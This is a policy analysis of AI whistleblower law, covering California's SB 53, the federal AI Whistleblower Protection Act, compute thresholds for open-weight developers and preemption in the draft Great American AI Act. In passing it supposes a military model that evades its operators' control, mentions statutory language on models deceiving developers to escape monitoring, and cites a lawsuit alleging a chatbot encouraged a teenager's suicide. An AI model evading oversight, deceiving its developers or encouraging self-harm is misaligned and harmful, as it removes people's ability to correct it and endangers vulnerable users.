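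In September 2026, after an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems, EFF urged legislators to base rules for frontier AI on cybersecurity best practices (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026, *EFF to Lawmakers*). *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, November 2026) also emphasised that good practices already existed. On its general AI page, EFF lists transparency measures among the existing tools it would consider before asking for new ones.

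EFF's doubts about some AI dangers may partly explain why it has not campaigned for these laws. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, argued that regulators should be "cutting through the hype" and that Anthropic's Mythos model was not uniquely dangerous enough to justify export controls. An organisation with that view may see little urgency in a law about catastrophic risk, but it would have no obvious reason to oppose one. EFF objects to requiring companies to get government permission to release models, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill requires this.

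The same article accuses the Pentagon of punishing Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for autonomous killing or spying on Americans. EFF had filed a court brief supporting the company. So EFF has defended an AI company against government retaliation, but it does not seem to have addressed AI companies' retaliation against their own staff in the same way.

The positions of the ACLU, Fight for the Future and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which defends journalists and their sources, are also unknown. None of them signed the letter for the federal bill or the whistleblower advocates' letter of December 2025. No statement from any of them on AI whistleblower laws has been found, though one may exist. The ACLU is unlikely to oppose either law, since it described itself in 2016 as a leader in efforts to secure strong whistleblower protections, but that description is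 not an endorsement.

### Users' private conversations

Protecting AI whistleblowers could conflict with protecting the people who use AI. The whistleblower advocates' letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), cites the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods. The signatories write that OpenAI's systems reportedly detected warning signs, but that no employee would have been legally protected for reporting them outside the company.

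That claim is too broad for New York but more plausible for California. SB 53's clause on dangers would not have helped even if it had been in force, because one user's death is far below its threshold for a catastrophe.

But if an employee had been free to report the case to a government agency, her best evidence would have been a teenager's private messages about wanting to die. EFF opposes letting the government obtain personal data without a warrant, and Guariglia asked Congress to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. A whistleblower who hands over a user's chats also gives the government private information without a warrant, even though she means to protect people.

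Many disclosures can avoid the problem. Klein showed EFF diagrams of AT&T's equipment, which revealed the surveillance without exposing any customer's emails. The December 2025 letter also mentions leaked guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic and sensual conversations with minors. The guidelines revealed the policy without anyone having to publish a child's messages. An AI worker could similarly report how often a safety system detected suicidal users and what the company did about it.

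Sometimes a whistleblower's evidence is users' conversations with a chatbot. Removing a name may not protect someone who has spent months telling the chatbot about their family and school. Congress could limit protection to workers who disclose no more user data than they reasonably believe is necessary. The rule would have to allow for honest mistakes. Otherwise, a company could search a whistleblower's report for one unnecessary message and use it to justify firing her.

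### When AI research becomes classified

A whistleblower law protects employees much less once officials classify the information. Noble and McSherry write that the federal government relied for years on Anthropic's models in its classified systems. As AI companies do more national security work, their employees may learn of dangers they cannot legally describe to most people who could act on them.

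The part of the Espionage Act that prosecutors used against Manning forbids giving information "relating to the national defense" to anyone not entitled to receive it. According to the ACLU's brief, a document's classification is relevant to whether the act covers it, but not decisive. The government must also show that the person had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country, but not that any harm occurred.

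Suppose an employee with a security clearance finds that a model built for the military can evade its operators' control. She could be committing a federal crime if she reports classified test results to California's Attorney General and the staff there have no authority to see them, even though SB 53 would otherwise protect her report. SB 53 is a state employment law and cannot protect her from federal prosecution. The federal bill may not help either, because it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. She would have to find an official with the right clearance, and she could not tell the public if that official ignored her.

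Classification is a bigger problem because officials seem to overuse it. The ACLU quotes one official's estimate that the government could safely release half of all classified documents, and another's that it could release 90 per cent. These are personal estimates from decades ago, but they suggest that officials could easily classify an embarrassing AI test result that poses no real threat to security. Guariglia asked Congress to write a law on classified information that would limit the executive branch's control over secrecy. Such a law might help AI workers on military projects more than an amendment to the whistleblower bill would.

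### Should the law protect leaks to the press?

Klein, Manning, Snowden and Haugen all sent information to the press or to a publisher of leaks. Only some of their disclosures, such as Klein's meetings with senators and Haugen's complaints to the SEC, resembled those the federal AI bill would protect. An AI worker who, like Klein, took evidence of a suspected crime to EFF's lawyers might have immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but not if she sent the same documents to a newspaper.

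The phone records case is a good argument for protecting leaks to the press. If Snowden had reported the programme only to a government official in confidence, the ACLU might never have learned that the government was collecting its phone records, and could not have brought the lawsuit it won. Public disclosure is also valuable when official channels fail, as EFF believes they did after Klein's disclosures, or when the government is involved in the misconduct.

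Some whistleblower advocates are more cautious. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sets out protections that would let workers share trade secrets with oversight bodies but prohibit public disclosure. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favours the federal bill over SB 53, partly because the bill also protects employers' legitimate interests. Caution makes sense for model weights or instructions for building a weapon, because nobody can withdraw them once they are published.

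It makes less sense for a report that managers ignored a failed safety test, because a journalist can describe the failure without explaining how to reproduce it. The ACLU's approach in Manning's case could be adapted here, so that a court would weigh the public value of a disclosure against the harm it could cause instead of treating every leak alike. But a worker would not know whether she was protected until a court decided, long after she had lost her job. The public disclosure amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose would give her more certainty, because it lists the permitted circumstances in advance.

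The Center for Democracy and Technology, Public Knowledge and Demand Progress supported the federal bill even though it does not protect leaks to the press.

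## Do the protections reach open-weight and small developers?

SB 53 makes no exception for open-weight models, but its whistleblower protections apply only to companies that have used a very large amount of computing power to train a model. Most companies that publish weights have used far less. The federal bill has no such threshold and would cover paid staff at almost any company, but not volunteers.

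### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications. Developers rarely publish their totals, but outsiders can estimate them by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), then by 6. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

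A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. Many developers work on a much smaller scale. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that trained a model with 8.59 billion parameters on about 10.5 trillion tokens. This took roughly 5.4 × 10^23 operations, or about 0.5% of the threshold.

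The largest open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate of training compute. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4-Pro model but only 49 billion active for each token. DeepSeek trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens, so the initial training took about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, just under a tenth of the threshold. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would wrongly put DeepSeek at three times the threshold.

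Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced an even larger open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts its active parameters at 104 billion. To reach 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to train the model on about 160 trillion tokens, five times as many as DeepSeek used.

These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks after its initial training, and SB 53 counts that too. But DeepSeek is very unlikely to have crossed the threshold, because that would have required nearly ten times as much computing for later training as for the initial run.

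Open-weight developers may soon cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate DeepSeek would pass 10^26 in late 2027, although it may not be able to obtain chips that quickly. Epoch AI has also warned that any fixed threshold will eventually cover many models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider the open-source community's views.

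### Smaller models from covered companies

SB 53's computing threshold determines which developers it covers, but an employee of a covered developer can also report dangers from its smaller models. Under the transparency rules, a catastrophic risk must come from a frontier model. The whistleblower sections instead cover risks from any "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data, with no minimum amount of computing.

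In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. If an OpenAI safety researcher found that this model could help someone build a biological weapon, SB 53 would protect her report. It would not protect an engineer who reported the same danger in a start-up's 70-billion-parameter model, even if the start-up's model took more computing to train and anyone could download it just as easily.

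A small company can be a frontier developer under SB 53, which covers a developer from the moment it begins training a large enough model. A start-up with 30 staff and rich investors could therefore qualify before it had any revenue. Revenue matters only for the additional duties of large frontier developers, such as running an anonymous reporting channel. The revenue of a developer's affiliates also counts. The statute defines an affiliate by control, so an investor with a minority stake and no control should not qualify as one, although the law firm Steptoe thinks affiliates could include major investors.

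### Fine-tuning someone else's model

SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the original training run together with those used in "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore be over the threshold.

The statute is less clear about companies that modify another company's model. Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a start-up fine-tunes it using 10^22 more. The finished model has taken more than 10^26 operations in total, and the statute does not require the earlier model to be the start-up's own. On this reading, the start-up becomes a frontier developer even though its own training used only one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

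But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up itself has used very little. This narrower reading is better because it gives those words a purpose and fits the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Courts might still reject it, because the same definition refers back to the rule that counts the original training run, and the act requires courts to interpret it liberally.

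The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) told companies that substantially modify large models to treat SB 53 as a near-term priority. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, recommends listing every model a company has trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimating the cumulative computing used for each. The law's computing threshold applies to each model separately, so a company should not add its models' totals together.

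The ambiguity makes little difference today. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 10 billion tokens would add about 3 × 10^21 operations, and the total would still be about a tenth of the threshold on either reading. The ambiguity will matter once a developer publishes the weights of a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Start-ups that modify that model will want the narrow reading, while any of their employees who report a danger will want the broad one.

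### Which developers are covered in late 2026?

In January 2026, LawAI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list was probably incomplete, because Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for SB 53 and called itself a frontier developer.

No public register of frontier developers exists, so the table combines estimates of computing power with what companies have published. The estimates for xAI, OpenAI and Alibaba come from Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, and those for Anthropic, Google, Meta and Z.ai come from its older list of the largest models. The DeepSeek and Moonshot figures use the formula above.

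| Developer | Largest available estimate for one model | Other evidence | Covered by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 | Named by LawAI | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Named by LawAI; framework addresses SB 53 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Framework written for SB 53 | Yes, by its own account |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5 × 10^25; no figure for recent models | Competes with the developers above and has ample computing power | Very likely |
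| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | Framework closely follows SB 53's wording | Likely |
| Microsoft | None | Appears on one published list | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | None | Probably not |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3: 2 × 10^25, assuming 32 trillion tokens | None | Probably not |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: 9.4 × 10^24 | None | Probably not |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25 | None | Probably not |

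The estimate for GPT-5 is below the threshold, but a developer needs only one model above it to qualify, and OpenAI has released several models since. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices align with SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). xAI may now be a large frontier developer too. Epoch AI lists it as SpaceXAI, and if it is under common control with SpaceX, the rocket company's revenue counts towards the $500 million.

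The list that includes Microsoft comes from Brookings, which estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. It is weak evidence about Microsoft, because the same article wrongly claims that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Grok 4 is estimated at five times the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published safety policies, but these don't prove coverage either, because companies began adopting them voluntarily years before SB 53.

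Meta built its reputation in AI on open-weight Llama models, the largest of which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which outsiders could use only through Meta's servers, and announced a new safety framework with it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In that framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers both open and closed releases, Meta promises a protocol for reporting catastrophic risks that create a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase also used in SB 53. Meta also promises to update people who make reports and to send the authorities summaries of risks from its internal use of models. SB 53 requires both of large developers.

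Meta's promise goes further than SB 53 in one respect. It protects all employees who report a breach of the framework in good faith, while SB 53 protects only covered employees who have reasonable cause. If Meta is a large frontier developer and this document is its official framework, breaking the promise could itself violate SB 53. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for retaliation that would otherwise risk a $10,000 penalty.

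To find out whether her company is covered, an employee can look for the notice of rights that every frontier developer must give its covered employees. A notice suggests that the company considers itself covered, but a missing notice is only weak evidence that it isn't.

LawAI points out that, even at covered companies, California's whistleblower rules apply only to employees whose contracts are under California law. A Google DeepMind researcher in London would normally have to rely on British law, and an OpenAI engineer in New York on section 740 of the state's labor law. If DeepSeek crossed the threshold, SB 53's whistleblower sections would not protect its employees in China.

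### The federal bill covers small employers but not volunteers

Under the federal bill, an employer is anyone engaged in commerce, or in an activity affecting it, who pays a covered individual "any compensation" for work. That would include a two-person start-up and a foundation that pays one programmer to maintain an open-source model. The bill also covers dangers from the use of AI, so an employer would not have to develop it. However, the definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

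The U.S. Congress text would not require a small employer to do anything in advance, such as set up a reporting channel, notify staff or publish a framework.

Open-source projects often depend on unpaid volunteers who write code, prepare data or test models. If a project's leaders removed a volunteer's access because she had reported a danger, she would have no claim against them under the bill, because they had not paid her for her work. Payment need not be a salary, however. A stipend or a bug bounty might be enough, and a volunteer could argue that free computing time was compensation too.

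The bill might help the many volunteers who have paid jobs elsewhere. It forbids an employer to punish someone for reporting an AI violation to the authorities, and it does not say that the employer must have committed the violation. Suppose a bank's programmer spends her evenings working on an open-weight model and reports a serious danger in it to a federal agency. If the bank dismissed her because it disliked the publicity, she could bring a claim against the bank under the bill, although the drafters may not have had this case in mind.

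### Is publishing the weights a security lapse?

The bill's clause on AI security vulnerabilities covers lapses that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art system "by theft or other means". A careless reader could take "other means" to include any download of published weights. An employee who opposed open release could then treat every such release as a vulnerability, especially because the definition mentions acquisition by a foreign entity.

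The better reading is that a deliberate release is not a vulnerability. A vulnerability requires a "failure or lapse in security" that lets someone acquire the system, and a company that publishes its weights has not failed to secure them. An employee who called the release a lapse would have trouble showing that her belief was reasonable. If she thought the release was dangerous, she would have to rely on the clause about substantial and specific dangers and explain what someone could do with the model.

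The security clause still matters to open-weight developers before they release a model. A company may plan to publish a model in June but keep it secret in April while testing it and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Until June, an employee could still report poor protection of the weights. The clause can matter after the release too, because the company may hold an earlier version without safeguards or a stronger model that it never intends to publish.

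Small developers would often fall outside this clause because it covers only systems comparable to or better than the state of the art. An 8-billion-parameter model would probably not qualify as a general-purpose system. The best open-weight models are harder to classify. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months. A court might consider such models comparable, but the bill gives no test for deciding.

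"Other means" could also cover distillation, in which one developer trains a model on answers from another developer's model. Letting a rival collect millions of answers might count as a security lapse, but the company's lawyers could argue that the rival had acquired only an imitation of its model. The bill does not settle this either.

### Five workers with the same warning

Suppose five people who work in California each discover that a model could give expert help in releasing a pathogen that might kill hundreds. The developer has broken no law. Its managers know about the danger but intend to release the model without further safeguards. Each person tells the state's Attorney General and then suffers retaliation. One of the five is a contract tester, a freelancer whom a large laboratory pays directly.

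Section 1102.5 would protect none of them, because they are reporting a danger rather than a violation of law. The middle column shows what would change if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer had also broken the law.

| Worker | SB 53 | Section 1102.5, if a law was broken | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a large laboratory | Protected | Protected | Protected |
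| Engineer at a 30-person open-weight start-up | Not protected: too little computing power | Protected | Protected |
| Unpaid contributor to an open-weight project | Not protected: not an employee | Not protected by the project | Not protected against the project |
| Contract tester | Not protected unless a court treats her as an employee | Same as SB 53 | Protected |
| Employee of a Chinese open-weight developer | Not protected: too little computing power | Protected | Protected |

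The legislature designed SB 53 for the safety researcher. Her company could not defend itself by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model already gave the same help, because the law excludes publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model.

The start-up engineer has less protection than the middle column suggests because fewer laws apply to her employer. At OpenAI, a false statement about catastrophic risk may violate SB 53, and any employee can report it under section 1102.5. That prohibition doesn't cover the start-up. If the start-up lied to customers about its safety tests, it might be breaking consumer protection law, and she could report that. If it said nothing and released the model, she would probably have to try a common-law claim.

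The contract tester's rights under California law depend on whether she counts as an employee. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she does. This would be much harder for someone hired for a two-week test.

If she worked for a testing company instead, the federal bill would not stop the laboratory from ending its arrangement with that company, leaving her employer with no work for her. To support wider coverage, Gitau and colleagues cite *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to employees of a public company's contractors. But the workers in that case sued their own employer, so the ruling does not address retaliation by the laboratory against a tester it does not employ.

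Even if the Chinese developer's next model crossed the threshold, the employee would also have to show that the company employing her was the frontier developer to be protected by SB 53. A foreign company may hire its American staff through a subsidiary while the parent trains the models. SB 53 bans retaliation by "a frontier developer" and mentions affiliates only when counting revenue, so the subsidiary could argue that the ban did not apply to it.

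Workers lost many cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on similar grounds. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because a private subsidiary employed the worker. Congress amended the act in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. The federal AI bill mostly avoids the problem because it applies to whoever pays the worker. The bill would probably not help her colleagues in China, because American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise.

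### Should small developers be exempt?

Anthropic praised SB 53 for sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens. Its own proposal for a federal law includes whistleblower protection but would apply only to established developers of the most capable models. Anthropic's reasoning is that start-ups building low-risk models should not have to pay to comply with rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

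This is a good argument for exempting them from safety frameworks and incident reports, which take staff time even when nothing goes wrong. It is a weaker argument for exempting them from a ban on retaliation, which creates little work for an employer until it punishes someone. Small companies in California already have to obey section 1102.5. Adding a right to report serious dangers would not require them to hire anyone.

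A dispute could still be hard on a small company. Managers at a 30-person company might have to keep working closely with an employee they no longer trusted. If the company lost a case under the federal bill, it could have to pay double the employee's back pay plus the employee's legal fees, and even if it won, it would have its own legal bills. Because everyone on a small team argues about the product, a court might also struggle to tell a safety warning from an ordinary disagreement.

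Employees of small companies need protection for other reasons. Anonymity offers little protection when only three people could have written a report. A start-up may also have no safety team or outside evaluators, so if the engineer who sees a problem stays silent, nobody else may notice it until the weights are public.

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The same page estimates that open-weight models are only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. SB 53 would not count an attack directed by a human as a catastrophic risk, but these results show how soon dangerous abilities can reach developers that use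 far less computing power. In the act's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

The better arrangement would keep the thresholds for frameworks, incident reports and anonymous channels, but remove them for protection from retaliation. California could do this by extending section 1102.5 to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers, as New York has done in section 740. If lawmakers worried that damages for one dismissal could ruin a start-up, they could limit some of those damages according to the employer's size, as federal employment discrimination law already does.

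## What happens to the agreement when the protections are bundled with other rules?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act deals only with whistleblower protections. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025, and 15 months later it had not become law. Since June 2026, members of Congress have tried to pass its protections, or similar ones, as part of larger packages, which have opponents that the bill never had.

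### The defence bill

Congress treats the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year, as a bill it has to pass, so members attach proposals that would never get floor time on their own. Grassley and Coons offered their whistleblower text as an amendment to it in June 2026, and Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

Senate Democrats then blocked the defence bill in July because they objected to the Trump administration's handling of the conflict with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats voting no for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach a contested voter identification bill before sending the package to the Senate, according to Lee (2026) in *House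 Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

The Senate's motion to take up the bill had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. A senator's amendment normally has to wait until that motion passes. In *POGO’s FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited*, Burger (2026) explained in September that the Senate might skip its own debate and negotiate with the House using only its committee's text. The whistleblower amendment would then probably become law only if the negotiators added it.

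An uncontested clause suits a manager's amendment, which is a bundle of changes that a bill's managers put forward together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) refers to a bipartisan one in the Senate. But the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the bill when the letter was written in October. In mid-November, some Democrats were trying to remove a provision on technology cooperation with Israel, according to Defense News' *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House's documents but no compromise text. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Congress had adopted the amendment.

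The episode shows that a popular clause can do little to help an unpopular bill. It is not evidence that anyone dislikes the protections, because the reported fights were about Iran, Israel and voting rules, and a senator who liked the amendment could still refuse to take up the bill that contained it.

### The Great American AI Act

Unlike the defence bill, the other large package, the Great American AI Act, is mostly about AI companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft on 4 June 2026 and asked for comments before introducing it (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Obernolte also sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and in 2024 Trahan pressed OpenAI about its safety record.

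The draft is 269 pages long. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed auditor to check their compliance twice a year. They could owe up to $1 million for each day they broke the rules. Other parts of the draft cover AI education, layoffs and sharing information about cyberattacks.

It is hard to tell from published summaries how much the whistleblower section of the draft Great American AI Act would protect. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, describes a ban on retaliation against employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* adds contractors, and says the reports can concern real or suspected "AI violations". Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act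 uses the same term, and defines it to include a failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger. The draft would protect some warnings about dangers that break no law if it uses that definition, but not if FPF's description is complete. Sayidali and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They call the right to report such dangers the defining feature of Grassley's bill, and count the draft as a step forward only "to an extent".

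Even the narrow version would do more inside this package than by itself, because a right to report violations of federal AI law means little while there are few such laws. The draft would create many. If a company skipped a test promised in its framework, or misled its auditor, an employee could report it as a violation. SB 53 already works this way for most employees in California.

Most of the critical safety incidents defined in SB 53 require actual harm, but FPF notes that the draft drops this requirement. An employee who knew that her company had concealed an incident could then report the concealment before anyone was injured. However, the draft's definition leaves out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which SB 53's definition includes.

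According to FPF, California's SB 53 and a similar bill in Illinois go further than the draft by requiring developers to tell covered employees about their rights and to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### What the critics objected to

For three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. This preemption would not affect state laws on the use of AI after its release, or laws that apply to everyone.

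Erin Houchin, a Republican who supports the draft, made the usual argument for preemption, that fifty different sets of state rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a much broader form of preemption, a ten-year pause on state AI laws, from a budget bill.

Preemption drew the loudest objections in June 2026. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act a year earlier, and had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state before the draft appeared. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk, but did not think it offered enough to justify overriding state laws.

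Labour unions and consumer advocates were also unhappy, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) connects the opposition to the freeze on state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also counts industry among the opponents, but industry had a different complaint. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could endanger companies' trade secrets.

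None of these critics is quoted objecting to the whistleblower section. Hedger's silence is the most informative, because California's trade groups had raised the same worry about trade secrets against SB 53's whistleblower clause in 2025. The whistleblower section may have looked harmless next to the audits, since an auditor with a legal right to unredacted documents threatens a company's secrets much more, and more regularly, than an occasional employee with a complaint.

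Preemption could also divide groups that agree on whistleblower protections. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the draft would override a California law requiring developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, freeing open-source developers and start-ups from that duty. An open-source developer might therefore welcome the clause that ARI was advertising against.

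### What would become of the state protections?

Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the state laws that the draft would "federalize", and says this would create national standards for whistleblower protection, among other things. Roll Call points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising a state law and preempting it. But Trahan's office, in the document that lists SB 53, also promises to preserve laws that apply generally, including "labor and workplace protections".

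Section 1107.1, which contains SB 53's ban on retaliation, fits neither description well. It is a workplace protection in California's Labor Code, but it applies only to frontier developers. A worker's lawyer could argue that a rule about firing people does not regulate how a company develops a model. The company would reply that California wrote the rule only for model developers, as part of an act on frontier models, and that the draft's sponsor listed that act. The draft's wording better supports the worker's argument. She would still be taking a risk by speaking, because she would have to decide before any court had ruled on the question.

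Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive because it covers every employer in the state, and it also protects reports of federal violations. If the draft had overridden those rules, an accountant at a large developer who discovered a broken safety promise could no longer report it as a breach of SB 53, but she could report it as a breach of the new federal rules. A safety researcher who finds a catastrophic danger but no violation has more to lose, since section 1107.1 is her main protection.

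Employees of a new, well-funded laboratory could lose both kinds of protection. SB 53 covers frontier developers even if they have no revenue. The draft would count a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, so a laboratory that had trained a very large model but sold nothing would have few federal duties. If the draft also overrode SB 53, the laboratory's employees would have little left to report under section 1102.5.

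New York and Illinois would lose less because they have general whistleblower laws. New York's RAISE Act relies on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers dangers in any industry. Illinois already had a similar law, but its legislature still included whistleblower rules in SB 315, a frontier AI bill that also requires outside audits and was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026.

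| | General law on reporting dangers that break no law | Whistleblower rules in the frontier AI law | Likely effect of the draft's preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None; section 1102.5 covers violations | SB 53: right to report catastrophic dangers, notice of rights, anonymous channel | Right to report violations survives; the rest is doubtful |
| New York | Section 740 | None of its own | Little or none |
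| Illinois | Yes | SB 315: notice of rights, anonymous channel | General right survives; the SB 315 rules are doubtful |

New York's lawmakers left a gap by not requiring an anonymous channel. But their choice protects more people and would be much harder for Congress to override by accident. This is another reason for California to extend section 1102.5 to reports of dangers. Congress could also remove the doubt for all three states with one sentence preserving state laws against retaliation.

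### Later proposals in Congress

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a narrower House bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) summarises the bill as covering audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. It is unclear whether the new bill includes the whistleblower section.

The Senate began its own talks after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, his resignation was a large part of what motivated the senators. The three leading the talks were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who had co-sponsored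 the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) describes the terms under discussion in September. Developers would owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had published no text, and the reported terms do not include protection for whistleblowers. The omission proves little about the bill itself, since reporters covering early talks concentrate on the largest disputes. Gold wrote on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*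 (2026), she reported renewed disagreement over how far it should go.

Under SB 53 and Grassley's bill, an official who hears that a model is dangerous needs some other law to act on the warning. The Senate proposal would let the government block releases, so an employee's warning could become its reason for stopping one. Open-weight developers have shown little concern about whistleblower clauses so far, but they would have good reason to read one closely if it came with this power, because a warning could then keep them from publishing their weights.

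### Agreement without shared reasons

In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept the same rule without agreeing on why it is right. One of his examples is protecting endangered species. Some people think humans have duties to nature, others worry about ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all support the same law without first settling their philosophical differences.

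Members of the coalition for the federal whistleblower bill had different aims, from protecting investors to protecting national security. Nobody had to rank those aims, because the bill served them all.

Bundling can force the groups to rank their aims. A safety group wants insiders to report dangers so that somebody can act on the reports. Protecting insiders is less useful to that group if the same package suspends the state rules that an Attorney General would have enforced. A group that supports whistleblowers as a matter of free speech loses less, and one that wants a single national rule may even prefer the package. The groups can therefore disagree about the bill while still agreeing about whistleblower protections.

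The agreement should survive when the added rules leave everyone's reasons for it intact, as CalCompute did in the spring version of SB 53. The transparency rules added later probably lost the bill some votes, but they also made its whistleblower protections more useful. Preemption is different because it takes away something that several of the whistleblower bill's strongest supporters want more than the bill. A coalition of whistleblower advocates had already rejected that trade in December 2025, six months before the Great American AI Act included a version of it.

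Sunstein's idea also points to a less visible danger, because people who support a clause for different reasons need different parts of it. Negotiators can remove a part that one group needs and still say that the bill protects whistleblowers. If negotiators cut the right to report dangers that break no law, The Anti-Fraud Coalition could still use what remained, because fraud is illegal, but the safety groups would lose the part they wanted. If negotiators kept that right but removed contractors, the safety groups would be only partly satisfied, and organisations concerned with workers' rights would have a new complaint.

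### Few opponents, few defenders

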